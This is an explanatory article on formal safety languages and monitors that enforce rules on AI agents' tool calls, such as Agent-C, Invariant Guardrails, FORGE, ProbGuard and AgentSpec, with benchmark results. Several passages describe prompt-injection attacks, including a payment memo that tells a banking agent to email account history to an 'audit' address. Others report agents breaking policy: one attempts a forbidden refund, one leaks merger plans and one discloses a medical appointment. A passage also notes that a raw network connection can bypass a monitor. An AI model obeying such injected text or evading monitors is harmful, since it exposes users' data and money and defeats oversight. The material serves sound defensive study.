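# Domain-specific languages for agent safety: how rules on an AI agent's tool calls are written and enforced, and what they guarantee

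## What is a safety language for an AI agent, and why use one?

A safety language for an AI agent is a small formal language in which a developer states what the agent may do, precisely enough for a separate program to check and enforce it. It is a domain-specific language (DSL), meaning a language built for one narrow job, as SQL is for querying databases. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing a tool, reading what the tool returns, and choosing again until it has finished the task. A tool is an ordinary function, such as one that sends an email or moves money, and a tool call is the model's request to run that function with particular arguments. A set of rules written in a safety language is a policy, and the program that checks the agent against it is a monitor. The monitor runs outside the model, so it applies a rule whether or not the model would have followed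 it.

For example, a small bank might have a payments assistant with four tools: `verify_user` checks a customer's identity, `read_account` returns the balance and recent transactions, `transfer` sends money, and `send_email` sends email. The bank wants four rules.

1. The agent verifies the user before it reads an account.
2. A transfer to a recipient who is not on the approved list needs the user's approval.
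3. Transfers to any one recipient total at most $500 a day.
4. Account data never goes to an unapproved address.

A human clerk could follow all four rules from a short written list. It is harder to get a language model to follow them every time, including when somebody is trying to trick it. It is also harder to write the rules in a form that a machine can check.

### The loop, and where a monitor can step in

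*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a safety language called Agent-C, divides the agent loop into five steps. In Infer, the runtime (the ordinary program wrapped around the model) sends the model everything so far and gets text back. In Invoke, if the text contains a tool call, the runtime extracts the function name and arguments. In Execute, the tool runs and returns an output. In Feedback, the runtime adds that output to the model's input, and the loop repeats. If the model writes text with no tool call, the loop reaches Terminate, where the session ends with that text as the final answer.

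Only Execute changes anything in the outside world. The model writes a string such as `transfer(to="Northside Plumbing", amount=300)`, and other software moves the money. A monitor has four chances to act after the model writes the string and before the money moves.

A monitor can step in while the model is still writing a tool call if it has access to the probabilities of the model's tokens, the small fragments of text that models produce. It can then discard a bad argument and have the model write another without starting over. The companies behind closed models do not expose those probabilities in full, so a monitor for these models has to wait for the whole call and ask for a new one if the call fails its check.

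It can act after the agent has finished writing the call but before the call runs. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose that something independent of the agent intercept and evaluate every tool call at this point. All four of the bank's rules can block calls here.

The monitor cannot stop a transfer after the tool has run, but it can still inspect the result before the model sees it. It might check the result for suspicious instructions, or label it confidential so that the agent cannot later email it outside the bank.

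The last time to check a rule is when the agent tries to finish. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent that must email every attendee after it moves a meeting. The agent can break that rule without making a forbidden call, by stopping before it sends the emails. Agent-C runs a check whenever the model tries to end the session, and records an error if required calls may still be outstanding.

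### The trace, and four kinds of rule

Whether a call is acceptable usually depends on what came before it, so the monitor keeps a trace, which is an ordered record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. In Kamath and colleagues' version, each event in the trace holds the tool's name, its arguments, any relevant facts about the tool's data just before the call, and the output. Rules combine predicates, which are true-or-false tests such as whether the amount is over $500, whether an earlier `verify_user` call succeeded, or whether the recipient is on the list.

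Here is a short trace from the payments assistant, with the last call still waiting for a decision.

```
1  verify_user(name="Dana Reyes", zip="60614")     -> user 4471
2  read_account(user=4471)                         -> balance $2,140
3  transfer(to="Northside Plumbing", amount=300)   -> sent
4  transfer(to="Northside Plumbing", amount=250)   -> (proposed)
```

Suppose the plumber is on the approved list. Call 4 is harmless by itself, so a monitor that checked each call separately would allow it. But calls 3 and 4 total $550, so the monitor should block call 4.

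The four rules require different things of a monitor. Rule 1 restricts the order of tool calls, so the monitor needs the trace to check it. The rule also has to be written carefully, because a loose version would let the agent verify Dana and then read someone else's account. Kamath and colleagues hit the same problem with a rule about retail orders. Their formal version requires that an earlier identity lookup succeeded, that the retail order exists, and that it belongs to the user the lookup returned.

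Rule 2 is about approval. To check it, the monitor has to look up the approved list, which is stored outside the trace, and it also needs a record of the user's consent. Kamath and colleagues add a tool whose only function is to write the user's approval into the trace. If the model calls such a tool, the record is only as reliable as the model. A stricter design would record approval directly from the user's click.

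Rule 3 requires keeping a running total of the amounts in past calls over a day, which may span several sessions. A trace that starts empty each session would not include the $300 that Dana sent at breakfast. The monitor therefore has to check the bank's own ledger, and the language needs a way to query it. Agent-C, for example, has read-only lookup functions, which the tool's developers supply.

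Rule 4, about data flow, is probably the hardest. It is easy to check an email's address but hard to check whether its body contains account data, because the model can paraphrase. For example, "a little over two thousand" gives away the balance without repeating a digit. Doshi and colleagues point out that a tool's output typically enters the model's context, where it can influence everything the model writes afterwards. A cautious monitor could therefore treat every email after `read_account` as if it held account data, which is safe but blocks many emails that contain none.

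### Why not just tell the model?

The easy alternative is to put the four rules in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. Models mostly follow them. Kamath and colleagues measured how often in simulated customer service tasks. With the policy in its prompt and no monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke no rule in 93% of ordinary retail runs and 70% of airline runs. When the simulated customer pushed for something forbidden, the retail figure fell to 24%. In one of those cases, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded the refund on PayPal, and the model attempted it even though the prompt prohibited it.

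That was a 2025 model, and newer ones may well do better, but their design gives reason to doubt that the rate will reach 100%. The system prompt, the user's messages and the output of every tool all reach the model as one stream of text. Current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data", according to a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) quoted by CyberScoop.

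Prompt injection exploits this. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as inserting malicious instructions into third-party data that the agent's tools process. An attacker targeting the payments assistant could send Dana one cent, with a memo saying that the agent must first email the full transaction history to an "audit" address. The next `read_account` call delivers the memo to the model, where it sits alongside the bank's real instructions. Doshi and colleagues cite a real case on GitHub, where injected instructions led an agent to read files in a private repository and publish their contents.

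Developers can build defences into the model, such as training it to give real instructions priority over text that merely resembles them. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) treats these defences as attempts to add this distinction to a technology that inherently lacks it. The agency prefers to regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system with real powers that an outsider can trick into using them for the outsider's benefit. More training does not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported a result in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. If the model will sometimes be tricked, it makes sense to limit what it can do when that happens.

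An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. In Doshi and colleagues' calendar example, a user books a medical appointment for a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent emails the user's colleagues to reschedule the meeting and tells them what the appointment is for.

### Formal rules and model judges

Another option is to have a second model act as judge. The judge reads a policy written in plain English and approves or rejects each action the agent proposes. *StepGuard* (2026), for instance, tests a guard model placed just before tool execution, where a formal monitor would usually go.

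Judges can apply rules that nobody knows how to formalise, such as "don't embarrass the customer". When Kamath and colleagues ran the retail tasks with an open model, Qwen3-32B, as the agent, a judge called DynaGuard raised conformance from 38% to 77%. But it let some plain violations through. In one run, a customer asked to return a camera, and the agent fetched and disclosed the order details without first checking who the customer was. The comparison is not entirely fair to judges, since DynaGuard is a small model and Kamath and colleagues did not try a frontier model as the judge.

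A stronger judge would still be a model, though. Doshi and colleagues argue that an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success and can tailor the attempts to the defence. The attacker's text may also mislead a judge that reads it.

A formal rule, by contrast, always gives the same result for the same call, trace and list. To check "The recipient is on the approved list", the monitor just looks up the recipient, so no phrasing in a memo line changes the result. But the monitor checks only what its predicates cover, so if somebody has added the attacker's address to the approved list, the email goes out.

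### The families of languages

Kamath and colleagues sort the earlier safety languages by technique into four groups, and present their own as a further approach:

- Observability-driven languages, such as Invariant Guardrails, match patterns of unsafe behaviour against the agent's recorded trace.
- Languages with predefined fallbacks, such as AgentSpec, attach to each rule a set response, for example stopping the agent or asking the user.
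- Languages with lazy evaluation, such as Quasar, hold tool calls back until the user has authorised them.
- Languages with model-driven rewriting, such as Progent, define permissions for tool calls and let a language model revise those permissions during the task.
- Languages of temporal constraints, such as Agent-C, state which calls must come before or after which others.

The groups can express some of the same rules. Kamath and colleagues wrote the same customer service policies in both AgentSpec and Agent-C to compare the two languages.

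### Two benchmarks

Most of the measured results for these languages come from two test suites. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for a shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). A language model plays the customer, following a hidden script. The agent gets a written policy and tools that read and write a database. The tools enforce some of the policy and leave the rest to the agent. Automatic scoring passes the agent only if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain any facts the customer needed.

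Yao and colleagues also measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. These estimates are then averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 runs has a pass^1 of 75% and a pass^2 of 15/28, or about 54%.

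Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring can miss policy violations. If an agent processes a return without asking the customer to confirm, it breaks the policy, but the database still ends up correct and the run counts as a success. Kamath and colleagues therefore check the trace separately for conformance, and count a task towards utility only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

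Sierra, the company behind the original benchmark, has since released *τ³-Bench*, which corrects faulty tasks in the older domains and adds a banking domain. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the banking domain, which has 97 tasks and rules scattered across 698 documents that the agent has to search. The best model at release completed about 25.5% of the tasks. Giving the models the relevant documents raised the best score only to about 40%, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page has since reached 51.3%. These scores measure task completion, and an agent can fail a task either by breaking a rule or by making some other mistake.

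AgentDojo, from Debenedetti and colleagues, tests how agents behave under attack. Its first version has 97 user tasks in four settings: office work, Slack, travel and banking. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gives 629 security cases. Banking has 16 tasks and 9 goals, so it accounts for 144 of them. In a typical case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but an attacker has planted text in the agent's data instructing it to send the attacker as much money as possible.

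In AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues report the share of tasks solved with no attack, the share solved under attack without harmful side effects, and the share of cases in which the attacker gets what they wanted. Ordinary code checks each outcome by inspecting the state of the simulated accounts and inboxes. They avoided using a model as the grader because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the grader too. AgentDojo has no counterpart to τ-bench's policy document, so anyone who tests a safety language on it must write a policy first.

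## How can rules matched against an agent's trace catch unsafe behaviour?

A monitor can compare an agent's trace with a list of patterns that describe unsafe behaviour each time the agent acts. Invariant Guardrails, a language for writing such patterns, was released on 17 April 2025 by Invariant Labs, a spin-off of ETH Zurich, according to Dhanave (2025), in *Contextual guardrails for agentic AI*. The language suits the kind of attack that AgentDojo simulates. For example, an agent that reads a stranger's email and then writes to an unknown address may be leaking data, even though reading an inbox and sending an email are each harmless on their own.

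### Writing a rule

A Guardrails rule starts with the word `raise` and an error message, followed by a list of conditions. This one catches any single transfer above $500:

```
raise "Transfer above the limit" if:
    (call: ToolCall)
    call is tool:transfer
    call.function.arguments.amount > 500
```

The first condition introduces a variable, `call`, which can stand for any tool call in the trace. The engine tries each tool call in turn and raises the error if one meets all the conditions. A variable can also stand for a `Message` (text from the user or the model) or a `ToolOutput` (what a tool returned). Conditions can compare an argument with a fixed value, a list or a regular expression (a text pattern). According to Invariant Labs' code repository, the language borrows from Python, the database query language Datalog, and Rego, a language for access policies.

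Rules about sequences use an arrow. The condition `(out: ToolOutput) -> (call: ToolCall)` matches any tool output that comes before any tool call, however many events lie between them. Another arrow, `~>`, matches only if the second event comes immediately after the first. Invariant Labs' *Dataflow Rules* uses `~>` to pair a tool call with its own result. A rule can also use `count` to set how many matches a pattern needs, which lets it catch an agent stuck in a loop of calls to the same tool.

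Some conditions can't be checked by comparing text alone, so Guardrails comes with detectors for other checks, including ones for personal data, API keys, prompt injections, copyrighted text and dangerous code. Invariant Labs' *Reference for Rule Writing* gives an example of each. A rule in Invariant Labs' *Securing Agents with Rules* blocks all email once the injection detector has flagged something in the inbox. Detectors make mistakes, so a rule that uses one is only as reliable as the detector.

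Even exact conditions are easy to get wrong. In the launch announcement, Invariant Labs gave a rule to stop the agent from emailing outsiders after it reads the inbox. The pattern for an outside address was `.*@[^ourcompany.com$].*`. The square brackets make it test only the first character after the @ sign, so it catches gmail.com but misses outlook.com, yahoo.com and every other domain that starts with a letter in "ourcompany.com". Another rule in the same announcement checks the domain correctly.

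### What the proxy can block

Guardrails gets the trace from Gateway, a proxy program that relays traffic between the agent and the model. The developer installs Gateway by changing the web address where the agent sends its model requests. Each request normally contains the whole conversation so far, so Gateway can read the trace from any single request. Gateway can also relay calls to tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

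According to Invariant Labs' *Guardrails in Gateway*, Gateway applies the rules twice per request, first to the conversation before the model sees it and then to the model's reply before the agent sees it. If the reply contains a forbidden transfer, Gateway withholds it and returns an HTTP error that identifies the broken rule and the events that broke it. The agent's runtime never receives the tool call, so it can't run it. To save time, the engine works out as much of each match as it can while the model is still generating its reply.

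A rule about a tool's output can match only after the tool has run. If `read_account` returns a memo containing a prompt injection, Gateway can still keep the memo from the model. But if a rule looks for the word "sent" in the output of `transfer`, the money has already been sent by the time the rule matches.

The developer also chooses what happens when a rule matches. In Invariant Labs' *Guardrails in Explorer*, the setting Block returns the error, while Log lets the request through and marks the violation in the stored trace. Developers can use Log to see how often a new rule fires on live traffic. They can also run rules over old traces to find violations after they have happened.

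Snyk, a software security company, announced in June 2025 that it had bought Invariant Labs. Its research arm, Snyk Labs, listed Guardrails among the acquired products. The Guardrails code and rule documentation are still public. Snyk has since been building commercial products for similar jobs. One of them, Agent Guard, blocks risky tool calls as an agent runs, and it was still in private preview in March 2026 (TechSpective, 2026). In June 2026, Snyk announced a suite for coding agents that would block destructive actions before they execute (Snyk, 2026). The part of this behaviour control that Snyk lists as live is a check that each MCP server is on the customer's allowed list, which is much simpler than matching a pattern against a trace.

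### Two of the bank's rules

The bank's Rule 1 requires the agent to verify the user before it reads an account. Guardrails rules describe what is forbidden, so the developer has to describe the violation, which is a read that has no matching verification before it.

```
raise "Account read without verifying its owner" if:
    (read: ToolCall)
    read is tool:read_account
    count(max=0):
        (check: ToolOutput)
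        check is tool:verify_user
        check -> read
        check.content.user == read.function.arguments.user
```

The line `count(max=0)` means nothing in the trace matches the indented pattern. The last condition ties the verified user to the account, so verifying Dana does not give access to anyone else's account. The company's reference shows `count` only with a minimum of two or more, so a developer should try this rule on recorded traces before relying on it. In Agent-C, a developer can state an order requirement directly.

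Rule 4 forbids sending account data to an unapproved address. It is easier to write, because it already describes something forbidden.

```
approved := ["dana.reyes@mail.example", "audit@bank.example"]

raise "Account data may reach an unapproved address" if:
    (out: ToolOutput) -> (call: ToolCall)
    out is tool:read_account
    call is tool:send_email
    not (call.function.arguments.to in approved)
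```

Now suppose Dana checks her balance and then asks the assistant to email her plumber, whose address is not on the list.

```
1  verify_user(name="Dana Reyes", zip="60614")  -> user 4471
2  read_account(user=4471)                      -> balance $2,140
3  send_email(to="jobs@northside.example",
              body="Is Friday at 3 still OK?")  -> (proposed)
```

Events 2 and 3 match the arrow, so Gateway blocks the email, although it contains no account data. The arrow tests only whether one event came after another. Invariant Labs describes it in its repository as meaning that data from the first call "can flow" into the second. In a single conversation, account data can flow into everything the agent does after it first reads the account, including the plumber's email. The developer could narrow the rule by searching the email for the figure 2,140, but then the rule would miss a paraphrase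 of the balance.

The rule can also miss a leak. Suppose the bank splits the work between two agents, one that reads accounts and one that writes emails, each with its own conversation. The first agent sends the second a summary of Dana's account, and the second emails it to an outsider. The second agent's trace contains no `read_account` call, so the rule never matches. If the bank merges both agents' events into one log, the rule catches the leak. But it also blocks every email to an unapproved address after the first account read, even if the agents never exchange a message.

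### Recording what each event depended on

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) replaces the log with a graph. Its system, FORGE, was formerly called the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems (PCAS). Each event is a node, and FORGE draws an edge from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. A model's message gets an edge from everything in the history that the model received, and a tool's result gets an edge from the call that produced it. When one agent writes to another, the message connects their histories. If no path connects two events, FORGE treats them as unrelated, regardless of which came first.

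Developers write FORGE policies in Datalog, in which a program consists of facts and of rules for deriving more facts. In slightly simplified notation, the bank's Rule 4 might look like this:

```
AccountData(e) :- ToolResult(e, "read_account").
AccountData(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), AccountData(d).
Deny(a) :- SendEmail(a, to), AccountData(a), not Approved(to).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first line marks the result of every `read_account` call as account data. The second line passes the mark to any event that depends on a marked event. Because this line refers to itself, the mark can travel along a chain of any length, across agents and tools. The third line denies any marked email to an unapproved address. In the bank with two agents, this policy blocks the leaked summary and allows an email unconnected to any account.

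Guardrails takes some ideas from Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues say that it lacks this kind of recursion, as well as dependence tracking and support for several agents. Datalog is also deliberately limited. Evaluating a Datalog policy always finishes and gives exactly one answer, and for a fixed policy the time grows only polynomially with the number of facts. These properties matter because the agent has to wait for the answer before it can act.

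The monitor holds each proposed action until the graph includes everything that led up to it. It then gathers facts about the action, the graph and the verified identity behind the request, and evaluates the policy. If the policy yields `Deny`, the monitor blocks the action and sends the agent an explanation. If it yields only `Allow`, the action goes ahead, and if it yields neither, the operator's default applies. In tests on customer service tasks, the median decision took less than a millisecond. Enforcement works only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and the graph includes every relevant dependency. For example, agent code that opens a raw network connection can bypass the monitor.

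Even with the graph, FORGE would block the email for Dana's plumber, as Guardrails does. A model's message depends on everything the model has read, so in a single conversation every action after `read_account` carries the mark. Palumbo and colleagues accept these extra edges in the graph because a missing edge could hide a leak. Dependencies inside a tool are also uncertain. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, notes that a filter on the request generally cannot determine which records contributed to the result.

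### What dependence tracking achieved in tests

Palumbo and colleagues' AgentDojo experiment gives an idea of the drawbacks of this caution. They used GPT-4o as the agent and ran two policies on the same monitor. The first, from an earlier system called FIDES, blocks consequential actions once untrusted text has entered the context, and blocks disclosure of confidential data to unauthorised destinations. The second checks each action separately, testing whether the user requested its effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source. They also tried a simpler defence, in which a model reads the user's request and picks the tools the agent may use. All four setups below repeat the user's request after each batch of tool outputs, which is itself a defence against injection.

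| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, FIDES policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, per-action policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The per-action policy completed almost twice as many tasks as the FIDES policy, with about the same security. It would probably let Dana email her plumber, since she asked for the email and supplied the address. But checking who requested an email is different from checking what it reveals, which is what Rule 4 concerns. The tool filter also did fairly well for something so simple. A developer who could tolerate attacks succeeding 3% of the time might reasonably prefer it, but an attacker who can keep trying will succeed quite quickly at that rate.

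Dependence tracking has a clearer advantage when several agents work together. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on MALADE, a group of agents that searches US drug labels for evidence linking a type of drug to a health outcome. Their policy required each agent session to get its own approval before reading the labels. A rule that checked only for an earlier approval somewhere in the log would have accepted one given to a different session. The agents made 40 unauthorised accesses in 15 runs without the monitor and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions.

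In another, small test, GPT-4.1-mini sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five attempts, even though its prompt warned against leaks. Each of three FORGE configurations stopped all five. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the average completion rate of three frontier models rose with the monitor from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks, but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) repeats an earlier headline figure for PCAS, a rise in policy compliance from 48% to 93%.

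Facts in ordinary Datalog are either true or false, which is awkward when a detector is only 80% sure that a document is sensitive. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how to attach probabilities to the starting facts and carry them through the graph. For example, if a denial requires two independent facts with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, the probability that the action breaks the policy is 0.4. The monitor could then block any action above a chosen level of risk.

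### Predicting a violation

Guardrails and FORGE both react to a forbidden action, but sometimes an agent can break a rule without taking one. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot may leave to fetch a package, which is allowed, and then break the rule by staying away too long. It would be better to intervene before the ten minutes are up.

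ProbGuard, first called Pro2Guard, uses an agent's past behaviour to estimate how likely it is to stay safe. The developer chooses a few predicates, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time is up. Each combination of answers is an abstract state, so each past trace becomes a sequence of states. ProbGuard counts how often each state followed each other state and turns the counts into probabilities. These form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of moving to each next state depends only on the current state. A move that never occurred in the past traces may still be possible, so ProbGuard normally adds one to the count of every move that the developer has not ruled out.

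For example, a chain might have three states. In Away, the stove is on and the robot is out of the kitchen. In Off, the robot has turned the stove off and the task is over. In Unsafe, the robot has been away too long. Suppose the past traces contain 97 steps that start in Away, of which 49 stay in Away, 39 reach Off and 9 reach Unsafe. Adding one to each count gives 50, 40 and 10 out of 100, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

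Let p be the probability that a robot now in Away never reaches Unsafe. It may reach Off at the next step, with probability 0.4, or stay in Away, with probability 0.5, and face the same odds again. So

p = 0.4 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.8.

ProbGuard steps in when this probability is below a threshold that the developer sets. With a threshold of 0.9 it would act here, and with 0.7 it would not. The same calculation applies to earlier states. Suppose a fourth state, in which the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on, leads to Away 25% of the time and to Off 75%. The probability of staying safe from there is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor would not step in while the robot was in the kitchen, but would as soon as it moved to Away.

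ProbGuard can respond by stopping the agent, or by adding a warning to the agent's prompt and letting it reconsider. Wang and colleagues compared the two responses on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
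| Warn, 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting made unsafe runs rare, but the agent finished only about one task in ten. Warnings seem to be a better compromise, since they cut unsafe runs by about two thirds and kept four fifths of the completed tasks. However, a warning is only more text in the prompt, and the model can ignore it. Warnings may therefore not be enough for developers who use a monitor because they do not trust the model to follow instructions.

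Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on simulated driving, using Apollo, a self-driving system that contains no language model. It predicted the violation in all seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead with a threshold of 0.7, but that threshold produced a false alarm on every safe run. At 0.3 there were no false alarms, but the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and the shortest would be of little use to a car.

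The probabilities are also rough, because Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 traces. They calculate that to be 95% confident that the error is at most 0.1, they would need between 185 and 1,016 traces for driving, and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household tasks. The formal accuracy guarantee therefore does not apply to the chains they tested, although their experiments suggest that the method can be useful with little data.

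More data would not fix a poor choice of predicates. If the bank's abstract states recorded only whether the user was verified, a customer who had sent the plumber $499 today would be in the same state as one who had sent nothing, so the chain would be useless for the daily limit in Rule 3. Prompt injection is probably a harder problem. The chain describes how the agent behaved in past runs, and ProbGuard does not update it while the agent is working. If none of those runs included an attack, the chain is a poor guide to what a hijacked agent will do next.

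## How do rules with fixed fallbacks work?

A monitor that finds a forbidden call has to do something about it. Guardrails returns an error, and FORGE blocks the action and explains why. In AgentSpec, a language from Singapore Management University, the response is part of each rule, so a developer can have one violation end the task and another merely prompt the user. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, illustrate this with an agent that can send money. The user's son Bob gets money regularly, so a payment to Bob should go through at once, but the agent should check with the user before it pays anyone outside the family. The rule looks like this:

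```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger
    Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

### The parts of a rule

The keyword `rule` introduces the rule's name, and `end` closes the rule. Between them, `trigger` gives the event at which AgentSpec evaluates the rule, `check` lists the predicates, and `enforce` lists the responses, or fallbacks.

AgentSpec has three general triggers. `before_action` occurs just before the agent runs an action, `state_change` when the agent's state changes, and `agent_finish` when the agent is about to end the task. `agent_finish` suits rules about what the agent must do before it ends the task, such as the rule that the calendar agent must email attendees. A trigger can also be more specific, such as a call to one tool or, in a self-driving car, the start of rain.

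The fallback applies only if every predicate in the `check` part is true. An exclamation mark before a predicate negates it. The predicates together describe the violation, not the permitted behavior, and the two are easy to confuse. Without its exclamation mark, the rule above would interrupt every payment to Bob and let payments to strangers through. If the `check` part is empty, the fallback applies every time the event occurs.

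AgentSpec's grammar has no "or". A developer who wants a prompt for any transfer that is large or goes abroad can write two rules, or write one rule with a predicate that tests for either condition. A single predicate can do this because it is an ordinary Python function, and AgentSpec does not restrict what it computes.

How well a rule protects the user therefore depends heavily on its Python functions. Wang and colleagues want their example rule to stop the agent from paying the wrong Bob, such as a new employee, but it will do so only if `is_to_family_member` compares account numbers. If the function just looks for the name "Bob" in a list of relatives, the agent pays the employee without a prompt.

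There are four kinds of response:

| Response | Keyword | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | `stop` | Ends the task in place of the planned action |
| User inspection | `user_inspection` | Asks the user whether to go ahead |
| Set action | `invoke_action` | Runs an action the developer chose, such as turning on a car's hazard lights |
| Self-examination | `llm_self_examine` | Tells the model which rule it broke and has it plan a different action |

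### The formal definition

Formally, a rule is a triple (η, P, E), where η is the triggering event, P is a set of predicates and E is a sequence of responses. Let u be the user's request and τ the trace so far, together with the action that the agent has planned. When η occurs, the agent violates the rule if

p(u, τ) = true for every p in P.

AgentSpec then applies each response in E to the trace. Stopping replaces the planned action with a finish action. User inspection leaves the trace unchanged if the user agrees and puts in the finish action if the user refuses. A set action adds the developer's action to the end of the trace. In self-examination, AgentSpec notifies the model of the violation in the form of a tool output, then adds the model's next planned action to the trace. After AgentSpec has applied every response of every violated rule, the agent either finishes or runs the last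 action in the trace.

Under this definition, a user who refuses one action ends the whole task. If the agent is paying three bills, the user cannot refuse the second and still have it pay the third. Wang and colleagues also set no priority among rules. If a transfer violates one rule that requires the user's approval and another that stops the agent, both responses apply, and the user may have to decide on a payment that will not happen.

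### Inside the agent loop

Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec on LangChain, a widely used framework for writing agents. A LangChain agent runs its loop through the function `iter_next_step`, which AgentSpec intercepts at three points, one for each of the three general triggers. `AgentAction` comes after the agent plans an action but before the action runs. `AgentStep` comes after the action produces a result, and `AgentFinish` comes after the agent completes its task.

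AgentSpec runs inside the agent's own program, whereas Guardrails' Gateway monitors the traffic between the agent and the model. AgentSpec's predicates can use anything the program can access, such as the bank's approved list, but each agent framework needs its own hooks. For Microsoft's AutoGen framework, Wang and colleagues suggest intercepting the function that handles tool calls.

The hooks also determine how closely AgentSpec can monitor an agent. When an agent writes and runs a Python program, LangChain treats the whole program as the input to a single action. AgentSpec can inspect the program's text before it runs, but it has no hook for the files the program opens or the connections it makes while running.

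The checks take very little time. Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average, and evaluating the predicates took 2.83 milliseconds for a code-writing agent and 1.11 milliseconds for a household robot. The agents' full runs averaged 25.4 and 9.82 seconds, respectively. Stopping the agent is practically instant, but the other responses take as long as the user, the model or the predefined action takes.

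### A transfer that needs approval

The bank's Rule 2, which requires the user's approval for a transfer to anyone not on the approved list, suits AgentSpec well:

```
rule @approve_new_recipient
trigger
    transfer
check
    !recipient_approved
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

In simplified Python, the predicate might be:

```
def recipient_approved(request, call, steps):
    return call.args["to"] in bank.approved_list()
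```

Here `request` is what the user asked for, `call` is the proposed tool call, and `steps` holds the earlier calls and their results. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tests AgentSpec on recorded traces and describes its predicates as having access to the same information.

Suppose Dana asks the assistant to pay a roofer who is not on the list.

```
1  verify_user(name="Dana Reyes", zip="60614")   -> user 4471
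2  transfer(to="Harbor Roofing", amount=300)     -> (proposed)
```

The model generates call 2, and LangChain turns it into a planned action. AgentSpec intercepts the action before it runs, checks that the tool is `transfer`, and evaluates the rule's only predicate, `recipient_approved`. The predicate returns false, which the exclamation mark changes to true, so the call violates the rule. AgentSpec pauses the agent and prompts Dana to approve or refuse the call. If she approves, the transfer runs as written, and if she refuses, the task ends. If she had asked to pay the plumber, who is on the list, the predicate would have returned true and AgentSpec would not have prompted her.

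Dana's answer goes to AgentSpec without passing through the model, so a hijacked model can't report that she approved when she didn't.

### Rules that depend on the past

Rule 1 requires the agent to verify a user before it reads that user's account. AgentSpec has no keyword for "before", but a predicate can search the earlier steps:

```
def owner_verified(request, call, steps):
    return any(s.tool == "verify_user"
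               and s.output.get("user") == call.args["user"]
               for s in steps)
```

A rule with the trigger `read_account` and the check `!owner_verified` catches any read without a matching verification. Self-examination seems a sensible fallback here because the model can easily fix the mistake by verifying the user first. Stopping would be safer, but it would end the task over a missed step.

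For Rule 3, the $500 daily limit, the predicate consults the bank's ledger instead of the earlier steps:

```
def over_daily_limit(request, call, steps):
    sent = ledger.sent_today(to=call.args["to"])
    return sent + call.args["amount"] > 500
```

This check can still fail if two sessions run at once. Both might find that Dana has sent nothing yet, and then each might send $300. To prevent this, the ledger itself would have to reserve the money when the monitor runs the check.

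So AgentSpec can enforce both rules, as long as somebody writes the right Python. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also note in *AutoSpec* that predicates can encode properties that depend on history. But in these two rules, the AgentSpec code supplies little more than the trigger and the fallback. The requirement is in the Python function, so a bank auditor who read only the rules would see the name `owner_verified` and would have to trust that the function checks what its name suggests. In Agent-C, by contrast, Kamath and colleagues provide a built-in `Before` predicate for this kind of requirement.

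### Results on risky code

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. For code, they used RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 risky instructions divided evenly into 25 categories. One instruction is to add a destructive command to a configuration file that runs at login. They wrote one rule for each category and gave the instructions to an agent that can run Python. When a program broke a rule, the researchers acted as the inspecting user and let it run if it could do no harm.

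They report results for each category separately. Added together, the counts are:

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Risky instructions given | 750 |
| Agent tried to run a program | 422 |
| Program broke a rule | 333 |
| Researchers released it as harmless | 58 |
| Researchers blocked it | 275 |

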